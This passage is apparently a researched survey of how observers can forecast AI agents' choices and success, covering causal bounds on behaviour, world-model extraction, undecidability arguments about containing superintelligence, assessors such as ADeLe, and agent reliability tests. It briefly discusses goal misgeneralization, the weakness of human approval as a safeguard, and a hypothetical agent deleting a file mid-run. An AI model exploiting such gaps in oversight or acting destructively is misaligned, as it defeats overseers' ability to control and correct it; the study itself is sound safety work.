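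Both models reproduce the training data exactly, but they make different predictions for the new patients. In model A, treatment 1 is better than treatment 0 (0.8 against 0.2), so an agent with this model will choose treatment 1. In model B, treatment 0 is better (0.8 against 0.4), so an agent with this model will choose treatment 0. Nothing in the training data shows which model the agent has.

The models agree on cases 1 and 4, because the drug changes nothing for patients whose blood pressure was already 1. They can differ on cases 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen those patients with a blood pressure of 1. This is enough to calculate the smallest advantage that each treatment could have over the other:

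- **Treatment 1 over treatment 0.** Treatment 1 succeeds in cases 1 and 4, which contributes 0.4, and treatment 0 succeeds in case 4, which contributes 0.2. In the worst model for treatment 1, it fails in the other three cases while treatment 0 succeeds in all of them. The advantage is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, as in model B.
- **Treatment 0 over treatment 1.** In the worst model for treatment 0, the three unseen cases go the other way. The advantage is then 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Model A comes close, at −0.6, and would reach −0.8 if treatment 1 also succeeded in case 2.

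The observer could rule out one treatment only if the other's smallest possible advantage were above zero. Both minimums are below zero, so the agent might choose either treatment. The data still narrow the range of possible advantages, because without them each could be as low as −1.

### When an observer can exclude a choice

The paper's first theorem extends this calculation to any intervention that fixes variables at known values. Call the new value z and the situation in which the agent chooses c, which might be the patient's age group. For each choice, the observer needs three figures from training. These are q, the share of cases that already had the value z; r, the share that had the value z and also fell in situation c; and u, the average utility in that share r. They give the lowest and highest expected utility that any fitting world model can assign to the choice:

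floor = u·r / (r + 1 − q)

ceiling = (u·r + 1 − q) / (r + 1 − q)

The observer can exclude a choice if and only if its ceiling is below another choice's floor. Strong predictability requires one choice's floor to be above the ceilings of all the others.

The term u·r is the utility that the observer has already seen under the new conditions. The term 1 − q is the share of training that gives no information about those conditions. The floor is the result if the cases in this share all fail completely, and the ceiling is the result if they all succeed completely. The term 1 − q also appears in the denominators because the intervention might bring those cases into situation c. In the medical example, the agent chooses for patients in general, so r equals q and the denominators equal 1.

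The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Whenever it fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two world models that fit the data but rank the choices differently. A better analysis of the same data would not settle the ranking unless it added an assumption.

If q and r are the same for two choices, the formula also implies that the floor for one can exceed the ceiling for the other only when r is greater than 1 − q. This is true even if one choice always succeeded in training and the other always failed. In the medical example, z would have to occur in more than half of training, but only 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1, so no pattern of outcomes could have excluded a treatment. If the figure had been 90%, with the same success rates among those patients, the floor for treatment 1 would have been 0.9 and the ceiling for treatment 0 would have been 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. The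 observer could then have excluded treatment 0.

If a situation makes up only a tenth of training, z would have to occur more than 90% of the time. By the same logic, training that always puts the coin at the end of a CoinRun level doesn't rule out any behaviour on levels where the coin is elsewhere.

### More evidence and weaker assumptions

Data from several environments can rule out more rival models. The second theorem covers an agent that is grounded in environments where some of the variables that the new intervention will fix are already fixed. The observer can use the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found in any of these environments.

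If the observer and the agent know only which variables will change, not how, no amount of training data can exclude any choice. Bellot and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which the medical agent moves to an older population where 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1. The agent and the observer know this percentage but not its cause. The table compares the results for this case with the original results and with those obtained by relaxing the assumptions in two ways.

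| Condition | Lower limit on advantage of treatment 1 | Lower limit on advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions, blood pressure set to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's model slightly wrong about training | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Agent pursues a related measure of success | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Agent pursues an unknown measure of success | −1 | −1 |
| Older population, cause of the change unknown | −0.55 | −1 |

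In the second row, the agent's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance. In the third, at least 90% of the observed successes also count as successes by the agent's own measure. The fourth row applies to goal misgeneralization. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's goal relates to the score, the agent's past behaviour doesn't rule out any later choice. If the agent notices only sizeable differences in utility, the observer must also show that the better choice is better by enough for the agent to notice.

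Knowledge about causes can narrow the range again. Suppose the observer knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, and that the agent's world model reflects this. The training results for patients with a blood pressure of 1 then carry over to the new patients, and the agent will choose treatment 1, which succeeded every time. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind also tightens the limits. In the five-case example, though, the assumption is false because the hidden case determines both blood pressure and outcome, so an observer who made it would be confident in a prediction that might be wrong.

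Observed behaviour leaves some questions about an agent's world model unanswered even when the environment stays the same. One standard of fairness is that the same decision would have the same expected result if the person belonged to another group, such as the other sex. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour can never show whether its model meets this standard, or even comes close.

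All these results concern what observers can know for certain. Models A and B can both fit the data without being equally likely, and an observer who knows how developers trained the agent may have good reason to favour one of them. Such judgements need a different check, which is how often the resulting forecasts come true. The calculations also assume unlimited data, ignore what an agent says it would do, and may be unreliable where feedback is important, as it is for most agents.

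### What a capable agent's policy reveals

The medical observer has difficulty because they don't know the agent's world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone can extract a world model from a sufficiently capable agent by examining its choices. The proof applies to environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals made of several steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger.

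Suppose that on every goal of up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who knows its policy can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07.

The extraction works by giving the agent pairs of alternatives. For example, a lever might work 70% of the time. The agent can aim for the lever to work at most r times in 100 pulls or more than r times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A capable agent aims for more than 50 successes when r is 50, but at most 90 when r is 90. It switches at a value of r close to 70, so an observer can estimate the lever's reliability from the agent's choices, even if nobody designed the agent to store that number.

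The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The models extracted from them still had a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

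*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. It also reduces the number of goals the agent must be competent at.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, challenge the premise of uniform competence. They consider suboptimal agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. For any required success ratio above zero, there is some goal on which such an agent falls short. They instead certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, and prove that any world model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from the real environment outside the certified transitions. Their procedure takes the true probability of a transition as an input, so it can only check an agent against an environment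 that the tester already understands.

An extracted world model is most useful to a forecaster when the environment stays the same and the goals change. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information needed to plan for new goals, although the theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses it for planning. The extracted model doesn't solve the medical observer's problem, because the observer needs to know how the agent's model handles a change to the environment itself. Grounding already means that the agent's model is right about the training environment, which is true of both models A and B.

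Richens and colleagues similarly argue that adapting to a new environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one, because transition probabilities usually don't reveal which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Their method also recovers the true environment, not the agent's picture of it. It can recover that picture if the observer assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to it, but the result is still a set of transition probabilities, so it usually doesn't reveal which variable the agent treats as the cause.

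### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after the writer Vernor Vinge, argues that as a program becomes more intelligent, people become less sure of its actions and more sure of the final outcome. The article uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves when they made it play better than any human, but they still knew that it would steer the game towards positions in which it won.

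Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains what it means to believe that the chess champion Garry Kasparov is a strong player without being able to predict his moves. An amateur trying to predict the next move of Kasparov or a lesser grandmaster can only guess what looks best, and will make the same guess for both. But believing that Kasparov is stronger changes the amateur's prediction of who will win.

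This reasoning works well for chess because the rules stay the same and everyone knows what counts as winning. In the medical case, the rules don't stay the same. If the agent has learned model B but model A is true, it will choose treatment 0 for the new patients and succeed with 20% of them, whereas treatment 1 would have succeeded with 80%. An observer who trusted the agent's record would be wrong about both its action and the outcome. To predict success in a new environment, the observer needs reason to think that both the agent's skill and its goal will carry over.

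Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its final goals. His proof is that if a person could predict all the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter.

The proof shows at most that no one can predict every decision. Many single decisions may still be easy to predict, such as a chess program's move when only one is legal. The proof also assumes that the predictor must rely on intelligence alone, but someone who runs a copy of a deterministic program on the same inputs can predict its output without understanding it.

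Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance and that people can often predict overall behaviour without the intermediate steps. The paper cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied processes that nobody can predict in detail without simulating every step and found that some are predictable on a coarser scale.

### Arguments from the halting problem

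Other arguments for unpredictability come from the theory of computation. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses this result to argue that no general procedure can determine whether a program will harm people.

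No checker can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will do something harmful. If one existed, it could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a program stops on a given input, we could write a new program that simulates the old one on that input and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm exactly when the old one stops, so checking it for harm would show whether the old one stops. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

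The usual reply is that these proofs rule out a single checker that works for every possible program, but don't show that any particular program is unpredictable. For example, a program that prints one word and stops is plainly harmless. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the proof for arbitrary systems but argue that developers can build systems from components already proved safe. They also point out that an ordinary neural network with L-bit inputs always finishes its calculation, so a tester could in principle check all 2^L inputs, though this would take far too long in practice. An agent that runs a model in a loop may never finish, but limiting the number of steps ensures that it does.

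*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) questions the argument from Rice's theorem even for arbitrary machines. It develops a separate formal account of machines' traits and concludes that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply that particular programs can be verified. Formal verification, which proves that software meets a specification, works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs. They argue that a superintelligent machine would take the state of the world as its input and could not do its work under such restrictions.

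In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a tester can in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. But the paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a certified property will survive the system's next change. Developers could restrict the changes that a particular system may make, although Gumbau Mezquita regards that as giving up some of the system's generality.

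These proofs have little bearing on whether someone can forecast a single run of a current agent, because such runs usually have a step limit and so must end. An observer with a copy of the agent could run it many times and record what it does, but the forecast would be only as good as the observer's reproduction of the new environment.

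## Forecasting whether a system will succeed on a new task

An observer who can't rule out any of an agent's choices may still be able to predict how likely the agent is to succeed. Zhou and colleagues want a research field, which they call predictable AI, to study such forecasts. In their framework, a forecaster receives a description of the task, the AI system and the user, and gives the probability of a good result without predicting the steps in between. They call the forecaster an assessor if it is a model trained for this purpose. An assessor learns from records of the tasks a system has completed or failed, so its developers don't need a theory of the system's goals or world model.

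### The best forecast in a chosen family

Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a chosen family can reach:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is the forecast probability, v is the actual result and S is a scoring rule. E is the average over tasks, users and chance, and the minimum is taken over all the predictors in the family. The scoring rule must give its best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability, as the Brier score does. Chance alone keeps Q at 0.09 or above for the erratic invoice agent. For any system, Q is higher than the limit set by chance if the predictors lack useful information or are too simple to use it.

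The value of Q therefore depends on the mix of tasks and users, the system, the indicator of success, and the family of predictors. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars. Each has an average success of 62.5%, but they fail under different combinations of fog and winding roads. If every journey either succeeds or fails, a forecaster who knows only the average gets a Brier score of 0.234 for all six.

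A simple curve based on how winding the road is gives good forecasts for car A, and one based on fog does the same for car B. Forecasting cars C and D requires both features. Cars E and F need a more complicated predictor, if their failures follow any pattern at all. Car C is therefore hard to predict from the route alone, but easy once a passenger has also seen the weather report.

The other three factors matter too. If the cars drive only on clear days, fog no longer helps to predict which journeys will go well. A software update can change where a car fails. And if a passenger starts to count a journey as successful only when it doesn't make them carsick, they can no longer rely on forecasts of safe arrival to judge whether it will succeed.

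### Four ways to route a complaint

In another example from Zhou and colleagues, an AI system routes each consumer complaint to one of five departments. The first department is correct for 35% of complaints, and the other four are correct for 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The paper compares four routers. For this example, it measures a router's predictability as the probability that the best predictor is right about whether the router will succeed on a given complaint.

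The last two columns of the table show how well a forecaster does by making the same forecast for every complaint, as a test of the published values.

| Router | Success rate | Published predictability | Share correct when always forecasting the likelier result | Brier score when always forecasting the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the fourth department | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
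| Picks at random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The published values for the first two routers don't fit the definition. The random router fails on 80% of complaints, so a forecaster who always says "fail" is right 80% of the time, not the published 20%. The same forecast is right 85% of the time about the router that always picks the fourth department. Zhou and colleagues cap that router's predictability at 0.70 because they assume 30% of the uncertainty in the task is irreducible. But a forecaster can say that the fourth department is probably wrong without knowing which one is correct.

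The point about randomness still holds after the correction. No forecaster can expect a score below 0.16 for the random router, because its choice has nothing to do with the complaint. The router that always picks the fourth department shows that a system's successes can be hard to predict even when its actions are completely predictable. A forecaster can improve on the starting score of 0.13 by recognising complaints meant for that department, but this means solving part of the original routing problem.

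Predictability alone is not enough to recommend a system, since the router that is always wrong is perfectly predictable but useless. Zhou and colleagues suggest weighing predictability against the success rate. In a competition for navigation agents, the entry Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, and some users might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

Forecasts can also improve the success rate by showing which tasks to refuse. In a study of four versions of GPT-3 that reformatted untidy data, a small assessor estimated the chance of success before the model ran. Refusing every task with an estimated chance below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The success rate on the remaining tasks was 69.2%, compared with 55.2% on all tasks. The models' own confidence gave slightly better forecasts but required running the model first.

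### Rating questions and models on the same scales

The most complete attempt to build assessors for general-purpose models is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate how much each question demands of whoever answers it, then measure each model's abilities on the same scales. They ran 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

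Of the 18 scales, eleven cover general abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely a similar question is to have appeared in books or online. Volume reflects how long the task is, so ten easy additions score higher than one. The researchers also record a nineteenth number, unguessability, which is low for multiple-choice questions with few options.

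GPT-4o rates every question from 0 to 5 on each of the 18 scales, using a written description and three examples for each level. A classic puzzle about a girl who doesn't know someone has moved her marble might get a 4 for modelling minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The researchers haven't yet calibrated the levels against real populations.

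To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the study's authors rated 50 questions on each scale and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs well, averaging 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. But the five raters knew the project well, so the result is weaker evidence that outsiders would read the scales the same way.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate its ability in, say, natural science, the researchers keep only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher than their demand for natural science. They plot the success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the curve crosses 50% at level 4.3.

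A model's estimated ability depends less on the choice of questions than its average score does. The Llama model answered 62% of the selected natural-science questions correctly. If a tester added 500 copies of each question at level 5, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its estimated ability would stay the same.

The scales can also explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, though both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability was 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning, well above the 2 and 1 at which a typical GSM8K problem is rated. The hard olympiad problems rate around 4 or 5 on some scales.

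### From ratings to forecasts

The ADeLe assessor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose estimates are averaged. The researchers trained a separate one for each language model. Each assessor estimates the probability that its model will answer a question correctly, using only the 19 numbers that describe the question.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the ADeLe assessor with two assessors that work from the question's text. One is a random forest that receives an average of numerical codes for the words. The other is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to forecast success. Training the Llama model took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each subject model, while training the ADeLe assessor took about four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings existed.

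The study measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For calibration error, it sorts the forecasts into ten bands and averages the gap between the forecast and the actual success rate in each band, so 0 is perfect. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate language models. "Familiar tasks" means new questions from tasks the assessor had trained on, and "new tasks" means tasks the researchers had left out of its training.

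| Assessor's input | Discrimination, familiar tasks | Discrimination, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Word codes | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| Full text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.043 | 0.075 |

The assessor that used ADeLe ratings discriminated between successes and failures better than the fine-tuned model only on new tasks, but it was better calibrated even on familiar ones. When the researchers held out whole benchmarks, its discrimination fell to 0.75 and its calibration error rose to 0.04. The other two assessors worsened much more. A forecaster who knows only a model's average score has a discrimination of 0.5 in every case.

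Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method is about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and the largest Llama model. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the method removes a little over half of the forecasting errors for GPT-4o.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues give two reasons for the decline on new benchmarks. The 20 benchmarks leave out many combinations of demands, so a new benchmark can require combinations for which the assessor had no training data. They also contain few extremely hard questions, and the best models often succeed even at level 5. The researchers expect that better coverage could make forecasts for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks, but they haven't tested this.

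Some of the assessor's success comes from the way people write benchmarks. In the study's supplement, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained an assessor on atypicality, volume and unguessability alone. Its discrimination was 0.742 on familiar tasks but only 0.644 on new benchmarks. Removing those three inputs from the full assessor lowered its discrimination only slightly. It fell from 0.839 to 0.827 on familiar tasks, and on new benchmarks it fell to 0.731. Most of the information that transfers therefore comes from the ratings of ability and knowledge.

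The supplement also tests a formula that compares abilities with demands directly, without a trained assessor. For each scale, it calculates 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the model's ability and d is the question's demand. For the Llama model with an ability of 4.3 in natural science, this gives 0.91 at level 2 and 0.33 at level 5. The formula combines the results for all the scales with the unguessability score, using an average that gives extra weight to low values because one missing ability can cause failure. Its discrimination was 0.757 and its calibration error was 0.106. The formula therefore ranks questions moderately well, but its probabilities need correction from actual results.

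### From answering questions to acting

All these forecasts are for models that receive a complete question and return an answer. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues leave agents, robots and systems that process images to later work, and their scales don't fully cover abilities such as navigation. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the study's preprint, adds that only a few of the benchmarks test interaction or adaptive decision-making.

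The general method could carry over to agents. A tester could rate tasks on suitable scales, record which ones an agent completes and train an assessor on the results. But the published accuracy figures can't be applied to agents in the same way.

A rating based on a task's initial instructions may miss much of what makes the task difficult for an agent, because some difficulties appear only during the run, such as when a tool fails or an early mistake leaves the project in a state nobody planned for. With an exam question, a rater can see everything before the model starts. Each assessor is also trained on the results of one system in one configuration, so changing the scaffold can make its predictions outdated.

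The test questions were also unusually clear and easy to grade. The researchers chose tasks with objective answers and excluded those that required long passages of text. They then removed more than a quarter of the sampled questions, mostly because GPT-4o judged them flawed or ambiguous, or because two automatic graders disagreed about an answer. This filtering makes sense for measuring ability, but an employer's instructions to an agent are often ambiguous, and people may disagree about whether the work was good.

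Forecasts were also less stable for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now power most agents. According to the preprint, their loss of discrimination on new benchmarks was between 0.05 and 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for other models. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the shortage of very hard questions would be a bigger problem for them.

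The ratings are also limited because they describe what a task demands, and an agent can fail even when it has all the necessary abilities. If an assessor were trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, the demand ratings would be almost the same after the coin moved, so the assessor would wrongly predict success. To predict such failures, it would need the coin's position as an input and training levels in which that position varied.

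### Forecasts for navigation agents

Some direct evidence about agents comes from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents carried out navigation tasks in a simulated arena. Zhou and colleagues report a study that compared five ways to forecast whether each entrant would succeed at each task.

| Information used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The more common result, stated with certainty | 0.453 |
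| Average success rate of all agents | 0.248 |
| Each agent's own success rate | 0.176 |
| Agent's identity and three features of the task | 0.154 |
| Agent's identity and all features of the task | 0.148 |

The size of the reward, its distance and its position along one axis of the arena together predicted success almost as well as the full list of features. This suggests that a forecaster may need to measure only a few things about a task.

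Little of the improvement from 0.453 to 0.148 came from information about the tasks. The first forecaster was wrong 45.3% of the time and made every prediction with complete certainty. Predicting the average probability instead reduced the score to 0.248, and adding the agent's identity reduced it to 0.176. Information about the task then lowered it by only 0.028, or 16%. The tasks also came from a single competition with one simulator, so the result shows that forecasters can distinguish tasks within a known environment but provides little evidence about how well they would do in a different one.

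### Human completion time

Researchers have found that the time a human expert needs for a task is, by itself, a useful predictor of whether an agent that works with software will succeed at it. The times come from HCAST, a set of software and cybersecurity tasks developed by the evaluation organisation METR. Zhou and colleagues report that an S-shaped curve fits agents' success rates well when they are plotted against the logarithm of this time.

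The curve gives the probability of success as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the human completion time, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success declines. For a hypothetical agent with h equal to one hour and k equal to 1, the forecast is 80% for a 15-minute task and 20% for a four-hour task.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fit to chances of failure that accumulate with each step. That explanation is close to the pᵗ formula for long tasks, but the formula produces a different curve. If an agent faced a constant risk of failure per minute and completed half of all one-hour tasks, it would complete 84% of 15-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour ones. The S-shaped curve predicts a higher success rate on long tasks.

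Differences between tasks could explain the gap. Some four-hour tasks may be routine, with a low risk per minute, and these keep the average success rate up. If the risk per minute varies among tasks according to an exponential distribution, the average success rate is exactly 1/(1 + t/h), the S-shaped curve with k equal to 1. In that case, two tasks of the same length can have very different chances of success, and a forecaster who knows only their length can't tell which is more likely to succeed.

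Completion time is also a weaker predictor of success for some kinds of work. In Khanal and colleagues' document processing tests, for example, scores hardly fell as tasks got longer.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* includes a similar measure called volume, which it defines as proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to read and complete a task. For questions that a model answers in one go, the assessor's most useful input was a rating of how far a question tests whether someone recognises the limits of their own knowledge. Volume was not among the six most useful inputs. A measure that predicts success well in one kind of work can therefore be a minor factor in another.

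In a new environment, people may not have done the task before, so a forecaster who relies on human completion time must estimate that time as well as the agent's chance of success.

### How well people forecast AI success

Most people who decide whether to give an AI system a task have no assessor and rely on their own judgement. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, who asked ordinary people in two online studies to forecast whether an AI system would succeed, and also ran a field test with a chatbot that advises parents. The participants' average Brier score was about 0.25, the score a person would get by answering "50%" every time, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor.

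The participants judged the AI system as if it were a person. They lost trust in it after one mistake on a question they considered easy, and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. This reasoning often works for people, because someone who can solve hard problems in a subject can usually solve the easy ones. It works less well for AI systems, whose abilities don't follow the same pattern. The participants also tended to delegate everything or nothing, when delegating only some of the work would have produced better results.

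People can have useful information about whether a model will succeed and still use it poorly. In other research that Zhou and colleagues summarise, people's ratings of how hard a question was predicted language models' success well. But the same people made poor use of difficulty when they had to spot and reject wrong answers. An assessor given those ratings could have made better use of them than the people did.

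These results concern chatbots and members of the public, so they don't show how well an engineer with access to an agent's logs would forecast. They are still relevant to the common safeguard of having a person approve an AI system's actions in advance. If that person's forecasts are no better than always guessing 50%, approval adds little protection unless the system displays a reliable estimate of its chance of success.

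### When nobody knows the mix of tasks

The main objection to this measure of predictability is that Q averages over a particular mix of tasks and users, and the tester doesn't know what the mix will be in a new environment. An assessor with a low loss on last year's tasks can have a high loss on next year's, like the forecaster whose rule about scanned invoices stopped working. Holding out whole benchmarks, as the ADeLe researchers did, is a better test than holding out single questions, but it still covers only benchmarks that researchers happened to write.

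Zhou and colleagues argue that a system doesn't have to succeed on every task if its users know which tasks it can handle. They define a validity envelope as the largest part of the task distribution in which average success is at least ω and the forecasting loss is at most σ. The people in charge choose both thresholds, let the system operate inside the envelope, and refuse or reassign tasks outside it. For example, a self-driving car that often fails on foggy mountain roads could still be reliable in the city on clear days.

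Because the two conditions apply to averages, the envelope can include tasks that are known to fail. The patterned invoice agent fails only on scans, which make up 10% of its invoices, and a forecaster who knows this has no loss. If ω is 0.9, the full set of invoices meets both conditions. The envelope is the largest set that does, so it includes the scans. Zhou and colleagues also discuss a method that avoids this by refusing each task whose own forecast is below a threshold.

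The envelope is also part of the original distribution, so it answers the objection only when people can recognise that a task lies outside it. They can do this if the assessor measures what has changed. For example, an assessor that measures fog and bends will reject a journey foggier than any the car has handled safely. It would approve a trip on an icy road with clear weather and few bends, because it doesn't measure ice. ADeLe's broad scales are meant to leave fewer changes unmeasured, and the discrimination of 0.75 on new benchmarks suggests that they partly succeed for written questions.

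With agents, a task can also begin inside the envelope and leave it because of what the agent does. Zhou and colleagues extend their definition to cover this case by letting the forecaster update the probability of success during a run, using the run's history so far. Someone can then stop the agent when the forecast drops too low. This limits later damage, but if the forecast drops because the agent has just deleted the only copy of a file, stopping the agent won't recover the file.

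## Fifteen models run repeatedly under changed conditions

A forecast based on an agent's past results assumes that the agent would get similar results on the same tasks again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this assumption for agents built on 15 language models. They gave each agent the same tasks several times, then changed the wording of the instructions, the format of the data and the condition of the tools. They conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability.

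### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars do not approve a system on its average performance alone. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed the standards in these fields and found four concerns that recur under different names:

- Consistency is how alike a system's behaviour is when it runs several times under the same conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically.
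- Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Aviation sensors, for example, must pass tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.
- Predictability has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. It is how well a system's own stated confidence matches its results. Many safety systems switch to a restricted "safe mode" when uncertainty is too high.
- Safety is how serious the consequences are when the system fails. The FAA's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

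Reliability engineers normally define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to agents, because it requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. An agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed. The researchers therefore present their scores as working measurements of behaviour, not as probabilities of failure in use.

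### Scoring repeated runs

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent's attempts at the same task end the same way. If the agent solves a task in a share p̂ of its runs, the task scores (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, one it solves half the time scores 0, and one it solves in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

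If the runs are independent, an agent with an 80% success rate has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding five times in a row.

Two other measures express the same difference as probabilities. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt, pass@5 is above 99.9% and pass^5 is 33%. If it instead always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the others, both are 80%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five candidate solutions and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a business that needs every customer with the same request to get the same correct treatment.

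Two runs can also reach the same result through different actions. Princeton's *Methodology* describes two ways to compare the actions in successful runs. One compares how often each type of action occurs. The other counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of actions into another, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1, so two ten-step runs that differ in two steps score 0.8.

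Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and similar quantities vary. The score is e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. A score of 0.69 means that the standard deviation averages about 37% of the mean.

For robustness, the researchers divide accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy and cap the result at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's confidence, so higher is better. For safety, the researchers multiply the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations (0.25, 0.5 or 1 each), then subtract the result from 1.

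The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### The tests

The researchers used all 165 tasks in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Each task is a question with a short factual answer, and finding it may require web searches, calculations or reading attached files. People typically get more than 90% of the questions right.

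Rabanser and colleagues also used the airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k. They kept only 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. As systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* explains, a second language model plays the customer, and the agent receives a policy document and tools for changing records. The agent succeeds if the final database matches the correct one.

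The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which released them between March 2024 and May 2026. Each benchmark had one scaffold. According to the paper, every agent attempted every task five times under unchanged conditions, followed by three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction that imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
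- Software introduced faults such as timeouts and server errors, with a 20% chance at each tool call.
- The format of tools and data changed, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

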